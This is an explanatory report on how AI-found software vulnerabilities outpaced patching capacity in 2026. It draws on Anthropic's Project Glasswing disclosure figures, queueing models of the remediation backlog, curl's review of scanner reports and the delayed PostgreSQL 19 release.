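# AI vulnerability discovery and the shortage of patching capacity in October 2026

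## From finding a software flaw to fixing it

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit, such as reading private files or taking control of a computer. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects users only once they install it. Getting from discovery to an installed patch takes several stages of work, and the people who find a flaw usually don't do most of it. For decades, finding flaws was slow and took rare skill, which kept the rest of the work manageable. In 2026, AI models made finding flaws fast and cheap, and software companies, volunteers and corporate security teams had more real flaws than they could repair.

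The remediation gap is the number of real flaws found in a given period minus the number fixed in that period. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic sent many of those reports without an independent check, so fewer than 5,087 of the flaws may be real.

### The path of one flaw

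wolfSSL is an open-source library for encrypted connections, a component that programmers build into their own products, and billions of devices use it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL and built an exploit for it, meaning a working attack. The exploit forged the certificates by which a device recognises a genuine website, so a criminal could have run a fake bank site that looked authentic to the customer. The flaw has since received a patch and the number CVE-2026-5194. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw a number, and people also call a single entry "a CVE".

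A flaw of this kind normally passes through nine steps: discovery, reproduction, triage, a private report, writing the fix, review, testing, release and installation. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD*, a guide from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the work among a finder, a reporter, a vendor and a deployer, with a coordinator to help when several parties must act together. In open-source projects, the vendor's work is done by a maintainer, who reviews, accepts and releases changes, often without pay.

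Discovery used to mean an expert reading code, or a "fuzzer" feeding a program odd inputs until it crashed. Reproduction means making the flaw happen again on demand, with a test case that anyone can run. These were the first steps that AI made easier, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains how it changed them for the Firefox browser. In Mozilla's early experiments, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read risky code without running it, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. The engineers then built a harness, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools. Each copy of the model gets one file to search and an instruction to find a bug there and build a test case. If the test case does not work, the model can discard the suspected bug before a person sees it.

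Triage means checking whether a reported flaw is real, judging how serious it is and deciding when to deal with it. A reported flaw that a reviewer confirms is called a true positive. Anthropic sends possible flaws to six outside security firms, whose staff reproduce each one, rate its severity and write up the real ones for the maintainer. Anthropic says this human work is what limits its reporting, and it and the firms have confirmed many flaws that they have not yet had the capacity to report. The maintainer then repeats some of the checks, because a report from a stranger may be wrong. AI initially made this harder because, as Mozilla points out, anyone can prompt a model for a plausible "problem" in some code, while answering the report is slow and expensive.

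The reporter normally follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maintainer privately and publishing details only after a fix or a deadline, conventionally 90 days. The embargo is the period in which those who know of the flaw keep it secret while someone prepares a fix. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* also makes private reports the default, and usually requires the maintainer's consent before publication. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company offers a candidate patch where it has one and tries to agree on a sustainable pace before sending a project a large batch of reports. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the policy cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension. The shorter deadlines are in tension with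 requests from some maintainers in May 2026, who asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

Someone then writes the fix in the upstream project, the original that others copy the software from. A reviewer reads the change, and tests have to show that it fixes the flaw without breaking something users depend on. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks, but that average can include only flaws that have been patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases. This step can take a lot of labour. Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes for Firefox in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. More than 100 people contributed code, and others handled triage, testing and releases. Mozilla kept up with the flaws its scanner found, but few open-source projects can call on a hundred programmers.

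At release, the fix has to reach the versions that people run. Many projects support several versions at once, so a maintainer must also apply the fix to the older supported ones, which is called backporting. If nobody does, the released software stays vulnerable even though the newest code is fixed. The researcher Roi Nisimi calls these omissions "backport gaps", and Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, says that finding them used to be very hard and is now very easy. That helps attackers too, because the public fix shows them where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises a broader argument by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, and that embargoes therefore protect less than they did and patches and releases must come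 faster.

Deployers are responsible for installing fixes. In the case of wolfSSL, a device maker has to take the fixed library into its own product and issue an update, and then the owner has to apply it. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, lists several reasons companies are slow to patch, including limited time slots for changes, testing requirements, dependence on vendors and the risk that an update breaks a working system. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration within days of each other, and Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, cite reporting that links them to the rush to patch. Waiting is also risky, because attackers can study a released patch to learn what to look for in unpatched machines. Attackers also use some flaws, called zero-days, before a fix is available.

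### The backlog as a queue

Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, treat this work as a queue. Vulnerabilities arrive, wait, and leave when someone patches them, and the maintainers are like clerks at a counter, each with a limited output. In simplified notation their equation is:

**new backlog = old backlog + valid reports − fixes**

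The remediation gap is the number of valid reports minus the number of fixes in a given period. While the gap stays positive, the backlog grows every week; when it is negative, the backlog shrinks, though never below zero. Etcibasi and colleagues fitted the full model to open-source bug records and to a logistics company's ticketing system. They estimated the number of people at work and their output with 91 to 96 per cent accuracy, using little more than the dates on which flaws entered and left the queue. This is decent evidence that the model describes real repair work.

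An invented example illustrates the effect of a faster scanner. A project's maintainers have a combined 40 hours a week for security. Checking a report takes one hour, fixing a real flaw takes four, and three in four reports describe a real flaw. The maintainers check every report before they fix anything.

| Invented project, per week | Reports | Real flaws | Hours checking | Hours left | Fixes | Change in backlog |
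|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scanner | 8 | 6 | 8 | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| Scanner triples the reports | 24 | 18 | 24 | 16 | 4 | +14 |
| Same, but a check takes 15 minutes | 24 | 18 | 6 | 34 | 8.5 | +9.5 |

At first the maintainers have eight hours to spare. Once the scanner triples the reports, checking them takes most of the week, and the maintainers fix fewer flaws than before. By the end of the fourth week, 56 real flaws are waiting. At four fixes a week, that is 14 weeks' work, so a flaw that joins the end of the queue will miss a 90-day deadline. After ten weeks the backlog is 140. In the last row, the scanner supplies a good test case with each report, as Mozilla's does, and a check takes a quarter of the time. The backlog still grows, even though the maintainers now fix more flaws than they did before the scanner was introduced.

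An increase of only a quarter, from the original eight reports a week to ten, would be enough to fill all 40 hours. Faghani's general rule is that the largest speed-up in discovery an organisation can absorb equals its fixing capacity divided by the rate at which valid findings arrive without AI.

In an old program that nobody changes, findings would surge once, a scanner could then run out of flaws to find, and the maintainers would eventually clear the backlog. Faghani's model allows for this but also includes new flaws, which come in with new code, updated components and changed settings. Over the long run, the backlog is stable only if valid findings arrive more slowly, on average, than people can fix them. Faghani adds that overload makes triage worse, because hurried reviewers let serious flaws wait behind minor ones.

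It is harder to say how much extra repair capacity would help. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems with discovery running at eight times its normal rate, and compared doubling repair capacity with weakening the connections through which an intruder spreads. According to the abstract, weakening the connections can do more in networks built around a few hubs. But in the results table for such a network, doubling repair capacity did better, with a risk score of 0.66 compared with 0.83 for weakening the connections. The inputs are assumed rather than measured, so neither score is a forecast for a real company.

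The simple equation also treats every fix as equal, but the order of fixes matters. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, used records from Apache and Mozilla to estimate that if the same staff always took the most severe items first, critical items would spend 227 fewer days in the queue at Apache and 59 fewer at Mozilla. Adding people may help less than the equation predicts, because a programmer who knows one component may be no use on another. When Stucke let teams in five organisations borrow colleagues with suitable expertise, the effect on their ability to handle critical items ranged from zero to 85 percentage points.

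After a maintainer releases a patch, every organisation that runs the software still has to apply it. Microsoft issued 1,413 fixes in its October 2026 update, which added to its customers' patching backlogs.

### April to October 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that only a small group, including more than 40 partners, would have access to it for defensive security work. On 1 May, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, based the warning on "technical debt", the old and insecure code that organisations have put off replacing. Computer Weekly quotes Whitehouse as expecting a "forced correction" across all types of software. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*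 reported that the agency advised organisations to prioritise internet-facing systems and automate updates where they could.

Three weeks later Anthropic announced that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. In June it nevertheless widened the search, adding roughly 150 organisations to the programme's existing group of about 50 partners (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

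Public CVE counts rose faster than forecasters expected. In June the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, predicted about 66,000 CVEs for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). By late July the US national database listed more than 45,000 for the year, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to Business Report's *AI is uncovering software security flaws at a record pace* (2026). The year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, by the count Hendrix and Faler cite. If the two counts are comparable, about 55,000 CVEs were added in less than four months, after the first 45,000 took almost seven.

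Microsoft's monthly updates also grew, reaching a record 622 fixes in July and more than twice that in October. The US government responded in July by opening a clearinghouse for reports of AI-found vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, had to release emergency fixes.

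AI accounts for only part of the rise. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, points out that the bodies that assign CVE numbers were also clearing old backlogs and many open-source projects were getting their first sustained scrutiny. CVE totals are a poor measure of the remediation gap, since an entry often appears together with its patch. They better indicate how much work the people who install updates will have.

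The 19 October 2026 edition of *AI Weekly*, a curated newsletter, carried three security items: Microsoft's update, an attack involving Google's Chrome browser, and the delay that bug reports had caused to version 19 of PostgreSQL, an open-source database. It advised readers to budget for repair before scanning. The newsletter condenses other people's reporting, so the original documents are better evidence on each case, but its advice is worth testing against the queue of flaws awaiting repair.

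The advice is sound for a team that already has a backlog. In the invented project, the scanner added 14 waiting flaws a week, and more repair hours would have reduced that number. The advice is weaker as a general rule, because a flaw that the owner has not found is still there, and an attacker with a similar model may find it first. An owner who knows of a flaw can sometimes switch off the affected feature until the patch is ready. Severity also matters more than the count, so a team with 140 known flaws may still want to know whether the next one is worse than all of them.

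## Anthropic's open-source scanning: 5,087 flaws reported, 629 patched

Anthropic's scans of open-source software are unusually well documented, because the company publishes a count for each stage between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. The scans are only one part of Project Glasswing, in which partner companies also use Anthropic's models on their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws for the whole project. Outsiders cannot track most of these. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that when a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, nothing appears in Anthropic's public records. Several outsiders have, however, been able to check the open-source figures.

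### How a finding reaches a maintainer

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone has looked at it. Candidates have become plentiful because the models improved quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

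Some candidates reach maintainers through the six outside security firms, which prioritise those that look critical or high in severity. Anthropic sends others directly, without checking them first, in some cases because a maintainer has asked to see everything. On 8 October 2026 it made direct reporting a standing service, OSS Scanner. Maintainers of important projects can enrol, and Anthropic then periodically scans their code for free and sends the results as soon as each scan ends. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many projects do not.

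If a patch arrives before the 90-day deadline, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, noticed that the policy also contained a different rule, under which Anthropic publishes after 90 days or once a patch is released, whichever comes first. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has been checking Anthropic's figures since April.

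While the window is open, outsiders cannot see the flaw and have to take Anthropic's word that it exists. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that "almost none" of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust.

Anthropic partly addresses this with a public ledger, which it opened on 22 May. For each finding, it writes a document in a fixed format that gives the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. It then runs the document through SHA-3-512, a function that turns any text into a 512-bit string called a hash. Changing one letter of the document changes the hash completely, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the document. Anthropic publishes the hash first, then the document when the disclosure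 window closes. Anyone can then hash the document and compare the result with the published hash.

A match proves that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding after publishing its hash, but not that the flaw was real or serious. It also doesn't establish when Anthropic found the flaw, because the "date committed" in the ledger comes from the company's own records and can predate the hash.

### The counts on 2 November 2026

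| Stage | Findings | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 | No outside firm has checked most of them |
| Candidates the firms had reviewed | 6,376 | Firms give priority to the ones that look serious |
| Candidates the firms had confirmed | 6,009 | Includes flaws that a maintainer may decline to fix |
| Reports sent after outside review | 1,862 | |
| Reports sent directly | 3,225 | May include false positives |
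| All reports sent | 5,087 | Spread over 680 projects |
| Reports that maintainers had answered | 3,635 | An answer may be a rejection |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 629 | Users may not have installed the patch |

Maintainers cannot see most of the backlog. The firms had not reviewed 31,590 of the candidates. Of these, 3,225 were reported directly, without that review, which leaves 28,365 that nobody had reviewed or sent on. Many of these are probably duplicates, harmless bugs or mistakes, but someone has to check them to find out.

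Work also piles up after the review. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone out by that route. The difference of 4,147 overstates the number of flaws waiting to be reported, because it includes some that other people had already reported, but there has been a backlog of confirmed flaws since the spring. In its May update, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 critical or high-severity flaws to maintainers, while another 827 had passed review and were waiting to be reported.

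Maintainers had answered 71% of the reports they received, but at least 3,006 of the answered reports had no known patch. Most of the drop from reports to patches therefore comes after maintainers have read the report. Maintainers rejected some of those 3,006 reports, so no patch is pending for those. Anthropic doesn't publish a count of rejections, so it is impossible to say how many of the 4,458 unpatched reports maintainers intend to act on.

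The dashboard also lists 733 public identifiers, which is more than the number of patches. Of these, 230 are CVE records and 503 are GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices on the site where many projects keep their code. The total doesn't show how many flaws maintainers have fixed, because one flaw can have both kinds of identifier and can receive either before its patch is out.

Anthropic has revealed the details of only a small part of the total, and those flaws vary widely in severity. One in Rocket.Chat, a messaging server, let a stranger bypass the login and gain an administrator's permissions. Another, in wolfSSL, is a two-byte memory overflow rated low.

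### Reporting sped up and patching did not

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, it added 3,491 reports and learned of 532 more patches, or about 21 reports and three patches a day. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports tripled from 1,499 to 4,458, growing by about 18 a day.

Figures from late August make the picture less favourable than the two end points suggest. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 2,096 ledger entries that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but not marked fixed, and 202 that it had marked fixed, for a total of about 2,300 reports. Garrity posted the count on 8 September, but the data appear to come from Anthropic's update of 26 August.

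| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Reported and not patched | 1,499 | about 1,880 | 4,458 |
| Patched share | 6% | about 18% | 12% |
| "Fixed", in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

If the August count is complete, maintainers received about seven reports a day until then and patched between three and four. Over the next ten weeks they received about 41 a day and patched three. The patched share rose to about 18% while Anthropic was reporting slowly, and fell when it reported faster. Maintainers patched flaws at much the same rate throughout, as one would expect if their working hours limited how many they could fix. Timing may also be part of the explanation, since they had had little time to patch the most recently reported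 flaws.

The reviewers were also falling further behind. On 8 October Anthropic counted more than 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 human reviews. By 2 November there were almost 9,000 more candidates but fewer than 400 more reviews. From 26 August to 2 November the firms reviewed about 20 candidates a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to get through the 28,365 candidates that nobody had reviewed or reported. In June, Garrity had estimated that the backlog at that time would take 2.4 years.

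Anthropic lowered three of its totals between its 2 October and 2 November updates, including the number of reports sent, because it had found that many of its reports duplicated one another. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, notes that Anthropic counted nearly 5,000 unverified direct reports in early October. A month later it counted 3,225. Anthropic therefore removed about a third of these reports from the count, and possibly more, since it may have sent new ones in the meantime. Maintainers had still received the duplicates. If Anthropic had sent all 1,654 findings that it now marks as duplicates, maintainers would have received about 31 reports a day since May, rather than 21.

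### How many of the reports are real

VulnCheck and Anthropic disagree most sharply about the true-positive rate, which rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions how the rate could rise while Anthropic was marking 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawing another 419.

Part of the answer is how Anthropic calculates the rate. It divides the number of findings the firms confirmed by the number they reviewed. A duplicate counts as confirmed because the flaw exists even if someone has already reported it. A flaw also counts if the maintainer probably won't fix it, for instance because it sits in code that an attacker can't normally reach. Anthropic justifies this by saying that the firms give their verdict before the maintainer has seen the report, and it treats the number of patches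 as the more reliable measure of impact. Marking duplicates therefore need not lower the rate, which measures only how often a firm that checks a candidate finds a real flaw. The firms have checked 17% of the candidates and give priority to those that look serious, so there is no particular reason to expect a rate of 94.2% among the rest.

The definition does not explain all of the increase. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the totals for 26 August, when the firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates and confirmed 4,576, leaving 432 unconfirmed. On 2 November only 367 were unconfirmed, although the firms had reviewed well over a thousand more candidates. New reviews can't lower that number, so at least 65 findings must have changed from unconfirmed to confirmed or left the count altogether. There may be a harmless reason,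 such as a firm revising a verdict or Anthropic removing repeated false alarms. Still, the rise from 91.4% to 94.2% is poor evidence that the models became more accurate over the autumn.

The curl project maintains a tool and programming library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that tens of billions of copies are in use. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code on the project's behalf and sent Stenberg a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The project's own security team, rather than a firm, spent some hours reviewing them and found that three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

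Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". But curl was a hard test, because the easy finds were gone: other AI tools had checked the same code in the preceding months and prompted between two and three hundred bug fixes. Stenberg also considers AI tools in general far better at finding flaws than earlier code analysers, and thanked Anthropic for the scan. Five findings are too few to give a rate.

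A larger sample comes from November, after curl had enrolled in OSS Scanner. On 5 November the project received 45 vulnerability reports in one email. Anthropic's analysis had rated 44 low and one medium. VulnCheck's review, written a few days later, found that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 reports published by then, accepted six as low-severity flaws and left nine undecided. Stenberg gives the initial verdicts on all 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it described.

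The curl project judged that 11% of the reports described a vulnerability and 91% described something wrong with the code. The second figure is close to the firms' 94%, which suggests that a good part of the dispute is about which bugs count as vulnerabilities, and much less of it is about whether the models invent bugs. Stenberg describes the reports as high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". The 11% also reflects curl's decision to raise its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, so more of the same reports might have counted a year earlier.

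The distinction matters less to the maintainers, who had to read all 45 reports to find the five. Stenberg complains that the reports are too long. Some came with a usable patch, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote. He is reconsidering whether curl should stay in the programme if the findings remain this minor.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how many real vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported, assuming that all 1,862 reports from the firms are real. If the direct reports are as good as the ones the firms checked, they add about 3,040 vulnerabilities, and some 4,270 remained unpatched on 2 November. If they are only as good as curl's 45, they add about 360, and some 1,590 remained unpatched. curl is one heavily inspected project with a strict standard, so the lower figure is more an extreme case than a forecast. Even in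 that case, there were more than twice as many unpatched vulnerabilities as patched ones.

Claude's severity ratings are less reliable than its judgments about whether a flaw is real. Among ledger entries rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's own data from May also suggest that the ratings run high. Of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated critical or high, reviewers agreed with the rating for 1,094, or 62.4%. Inflated ratings make a backlog harder to prioritize, because when nine findings in ten are rated critical or high, the ratings do little to show which to look at first. Garrity also objects that Anthropic does not publish the reasoning behind each rating, which makes it hard to see where the model goes wrong.

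### Why VulnCheck counted 217 fixes

VulnCheck's November review put the number of fixed flaws at 217, only 15 more than in September. The dashboard gives 629 for the same date, and both numbers come from Anthropic.

The 217 is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed". The 629 is the number of reported flaws for which a maintainer has since released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. Poireault lists the other ledger entries as 4,866 reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, only four fewer than the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports. The other 412 patched flaws must therefore be among the entries that the ledger still lists as reported.

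The disclosure window probably accounts for some of the delay. Anthropic keeps the project and the type of flaw secret until the window closes, generally 45 days after a patch. In September, Garrity could match all 202 fixed entries to 113 named projects, which suggests that an entry is marked "fixed" only when Anthropic reveals it. But the window can't explain all of the delay, because the dashboard already showed 421 patched flaws on 26 August. By 2 November those patches were all at least 68 days old, and the ledger still had only 217 fixed entries. Unless Anthropic had granted many exceptions, or had since dropped many of these flaws as duplicates, the ledger was about 200 entries behind.

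The 629 figure is the better measure of how much maintainers have repaired. VulnCheck's own research supports it, since Garrity has separately traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger's fixed entries. Maintainers continued to release about three patches a day between the late-August update and November, when the dashboard's total rose by 208, even though only 15 new "fixed" labels appeared.

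VulnCheck's criticism of the ledger as a public record is better supported. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, and after opening it on 22 May made no change until about the start of September. In June, Garrity had counted ten undisclosed findings that were already past the 90-day deadline and 168 more that would reach it within a month. Anthropic may have extended some deadlines or published some details elsewhere, but anyone relying on the ledger would have learned nothing about them all summer. Cornelißen checked VulnCheck's November review against the dashboard and found the individual figures correct and the complaint about the load on maintainers fair, but considered VulnCheck's reading of the figures too harsh in places. Cornelißen adds that the review ends with advertising for VulnCheck's own products.

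Garrity also asks whether the flaws matter to attackers. VulnCheck knows of attacks using two of the 442 CVEs. One of the two, in the publishing system Ghost, let anyone read its database without logging in. The low number of attacks could mean that most of the flaws are of little use to an intruder, or that the patches came in time, which was the purpose of the project.

### Why so few patches

In May, Anthropic gave several reasons why the patched share was only 6%. Most of the 90-day windows had only just opened. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches with Claude and probably misses some. Maintainers were also already overloaded when the reports arrived.

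The first of these reasons has weakened with time. By November, the 1,596 reports sent before 22 May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, 967 of them would still have no known fix. Some were surely false alarms, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 without an independent check, and it may later have dropped others as duplicates. But a 90-day window is unlikely to explain so many reports without a known fix.

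Overload fits better with what happened elsewhere. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for companies, customers used an Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers and a disclosure process. Anthropic has been quick to fix its own systems too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) appeared on 30 November, when the latest open-source figure was still the 629 patches from four weeks earlier. An internal "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability in a public library, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an organisation with paid staff and control of its own code can work through a long list of fixes.

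Checking findings more carefully before reporting them may also help. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws in open-source software, which has reported 120 findings to 15 projects and seen 80% of them fixed. That is eight reports per project, and Anthropic's average is about seven and a half, so the average number of reports can't explain the difference in fix rates. Cornelißen attributes the high rate to having someone check every finding and attach a reproducible demonstration before a maintainer sees it. The sample is tiny, the figures are Cornelißen's own, and the projects may have been unusually responsive. Anthropic also doesn't have enough people to do this kind of checking.

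Holding findings back until someone can check them is also risky, because other people are searching the same code. Of the flaws that Anthropic had revealed by September, 18 already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. One was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The security company AISLE had found it and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report arrived. These overlaps only wasted effort, but an attacker who found the same flaw could exploit it instead of sending a patch.

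Anthropic announced shorter deadlines on 16 November in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) gives the justification that AI makes it more likely that someone else will discover the same flaw, so keeping it secret for 90 days protects users less than it used to. This is a good argument about secrecy, but a shorter deadline doesn't increase the hours maintainers can spend on patches. If patches keep arriving at three a day, Anthropic will have to grant many extensions in 2027, report fewer flaws, or publish the details of many unpatched ones.

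## PostgreSQL 19: a database release delayed by bug reports

Anthropic's figures cover patches but not the other work maintainers put off to write them. PostgreSQL, an open-source database, is a useful case because its developers discuss their plans on public mailing lists. In 2026 they released their yearly version about five weeks later than usual and left out several features they had already built. Many of the reports that led to this were about ordinary bugs, which can lose data or produce a wrong answer but don't help an attacker.

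PostgreSQL stores an organisation's records in linked tables and answers queries about them. Developers around the world have worked on it as an open-source project for 30 years, and its oldest code is about 40 years old. Its maintainers are called committers because only they can "commit" a change, or record it in the official code.

### The release moves to November

Developers can add features to each yearly version until the feature freeze in April. In March 2026 Nathan Bossart, a member of that year's release management team, told them that nothing new could go into version 19 after 8 April. Users then test a series of beta versions over the summer, while the committers fix reported bugs or remove troublesome features. For the past decade the finished version has come out between mid-September and mid-October, according to *Postgres 19 is late, and it's AI's fault* (2026) by Robert Haas,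 a PostgreSQL committer who works at the data company Databricks.

The schedule began to slip on 3 September, when Jonathan Katz, a member of the project's core team, postponed the fourth beta to 24 September. In *PostgreSQL 19 Beta 4 release date*, Katz (2026) attributed the delay to an "influx of issues" but still hoped to release version 19 by the end of October.

The first release candidate, a version that should be almost identical to the finished one, came out on 15 October. By then the target for the final release was 19 November. PostgreSQL Global Development Group's *PostgreSQL 19 RC 1 Released!* (2026) explains that a routine update to the older versions, due on 12 November, would contain a large number of fixes, and that the release team wanted those fixes in version 19 before releasing it. The update fixed 52 vulnerabilities and more than 140 other bugs. The group issued it for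 five older versions and published a second release candidate on the same day.

Version 19 shipped on 19 November (PostgreSQL Global Development Group, *PostgreSQL 19 Released!*, 2026). The last five weeks of the delay therefore came more from repairs to software already in use than from unfinished features. If version 19 had shipped in October, its first users would probably have needed a large security update within a month.

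### The withdrawn features

Version 19 had also lost features. Peter Eisentraut, a committer who had worked on some of them, estimates in *The reverts will continue until morale improves* (2026) that the project withdrew 8 to 10 significant features after the beta period began, depending on how they are counted, compared with perhaps one normally. *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* (2026) gives dates for five of the withdrawals, all within three weeks.

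| Feature | Purpose | Withdrawn in 2026 | Kept in development for version 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERGE/SPLIT PARTITION | Join or divide the pieces of a large table | 27 August | No |
| SQL/PGQ | Query data as a network of connected items | 7 September | No |
| pg_get_*_ddl() functions | Produce the commands that would recreate part of a database | 12 September | Yes |
| FOR PORTION OF | Change a record for only part of the period it covers | 15 September | No |
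| Online data checksums | Turn corruption checks on or off while the database runs | 16 September | Yes |

Both removed features had taken substantial work. Command Prompt's *Two features just left PostgreSQL 19* counts 47 commits removed with SQL/PGQ and 14 with MERGE/SPLIT PARTITION.

Some of the defects were not security flaws but were still serious for users. An administrator can divide a large table into partitions, each with its own rules about what data it accepts. In one test in *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19*, merging two partitions silently deleted such a rule, and the database then accepted a row it had previously refused. In another test, a stored value of 26 became 1,300. Zsolt Parragi, a developer at the database company Percona, had reported five design problems with the feature on 23 July. On 26 August the release management team asked for its withdrawal because it still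 needed substantial changes, and Alexander Korotkov removed it the next day.

FOR PORTION OF failed when two people changed the same record at once. Suppose a contract covers 2007 to 2012. One user edits the first three years, and a second user tries to edit 2011 before the first edit is complete. The database would make the second user wait, then fail to apply the second edit without giving an error. The feature's documentation described the problem and said that locking the record first would avoid it. Another developer, Andres Freund, suggested returning an error so that the user's program would retry. Eisentraut did not find the feature convincing with that limitation, and thought the week before the last beta was too late to explore alternatives.

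The committers could have released these features and repaired them later, but some repairs become much harder after a release. PostgreSQL stores descriptions of a database's contents in internal tables called system catalogs, and the project avoids changing the structure of these catalogs in minor updates. Two weeks before SQL/PGQ was withdrawn, developers were still discussing fixes that would have changed that structure. Tom Lane, another committer, offered to bet dinner that if SQL/PGQ shipped, people would find bugs in it that nobody could fix until version 20. The release management team concluded that withdrawing it would remove the time pressure and let developers fix it without staying compatible with a released version. Eisentraut agreed and removed it on 7 September.

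Lane made the bet in *scary patch contest* (Haas, 2026), a discussion that Haas had started on 25 August with a list of version 19's riskiest features. Haas had asked Claude to rank them by the bugs fixed since the freeze. The six features on the list had needed about 110 fixes, and the summary described only five of those as related to security. A few of the other bugs, such as one that wrote outside the permitted memory, might also have been useful to an attacker, but most of the bugs on the list involved wrong results, crashes and features that did not work together. One participant warned that different models give very different results on tasks like this ranking.

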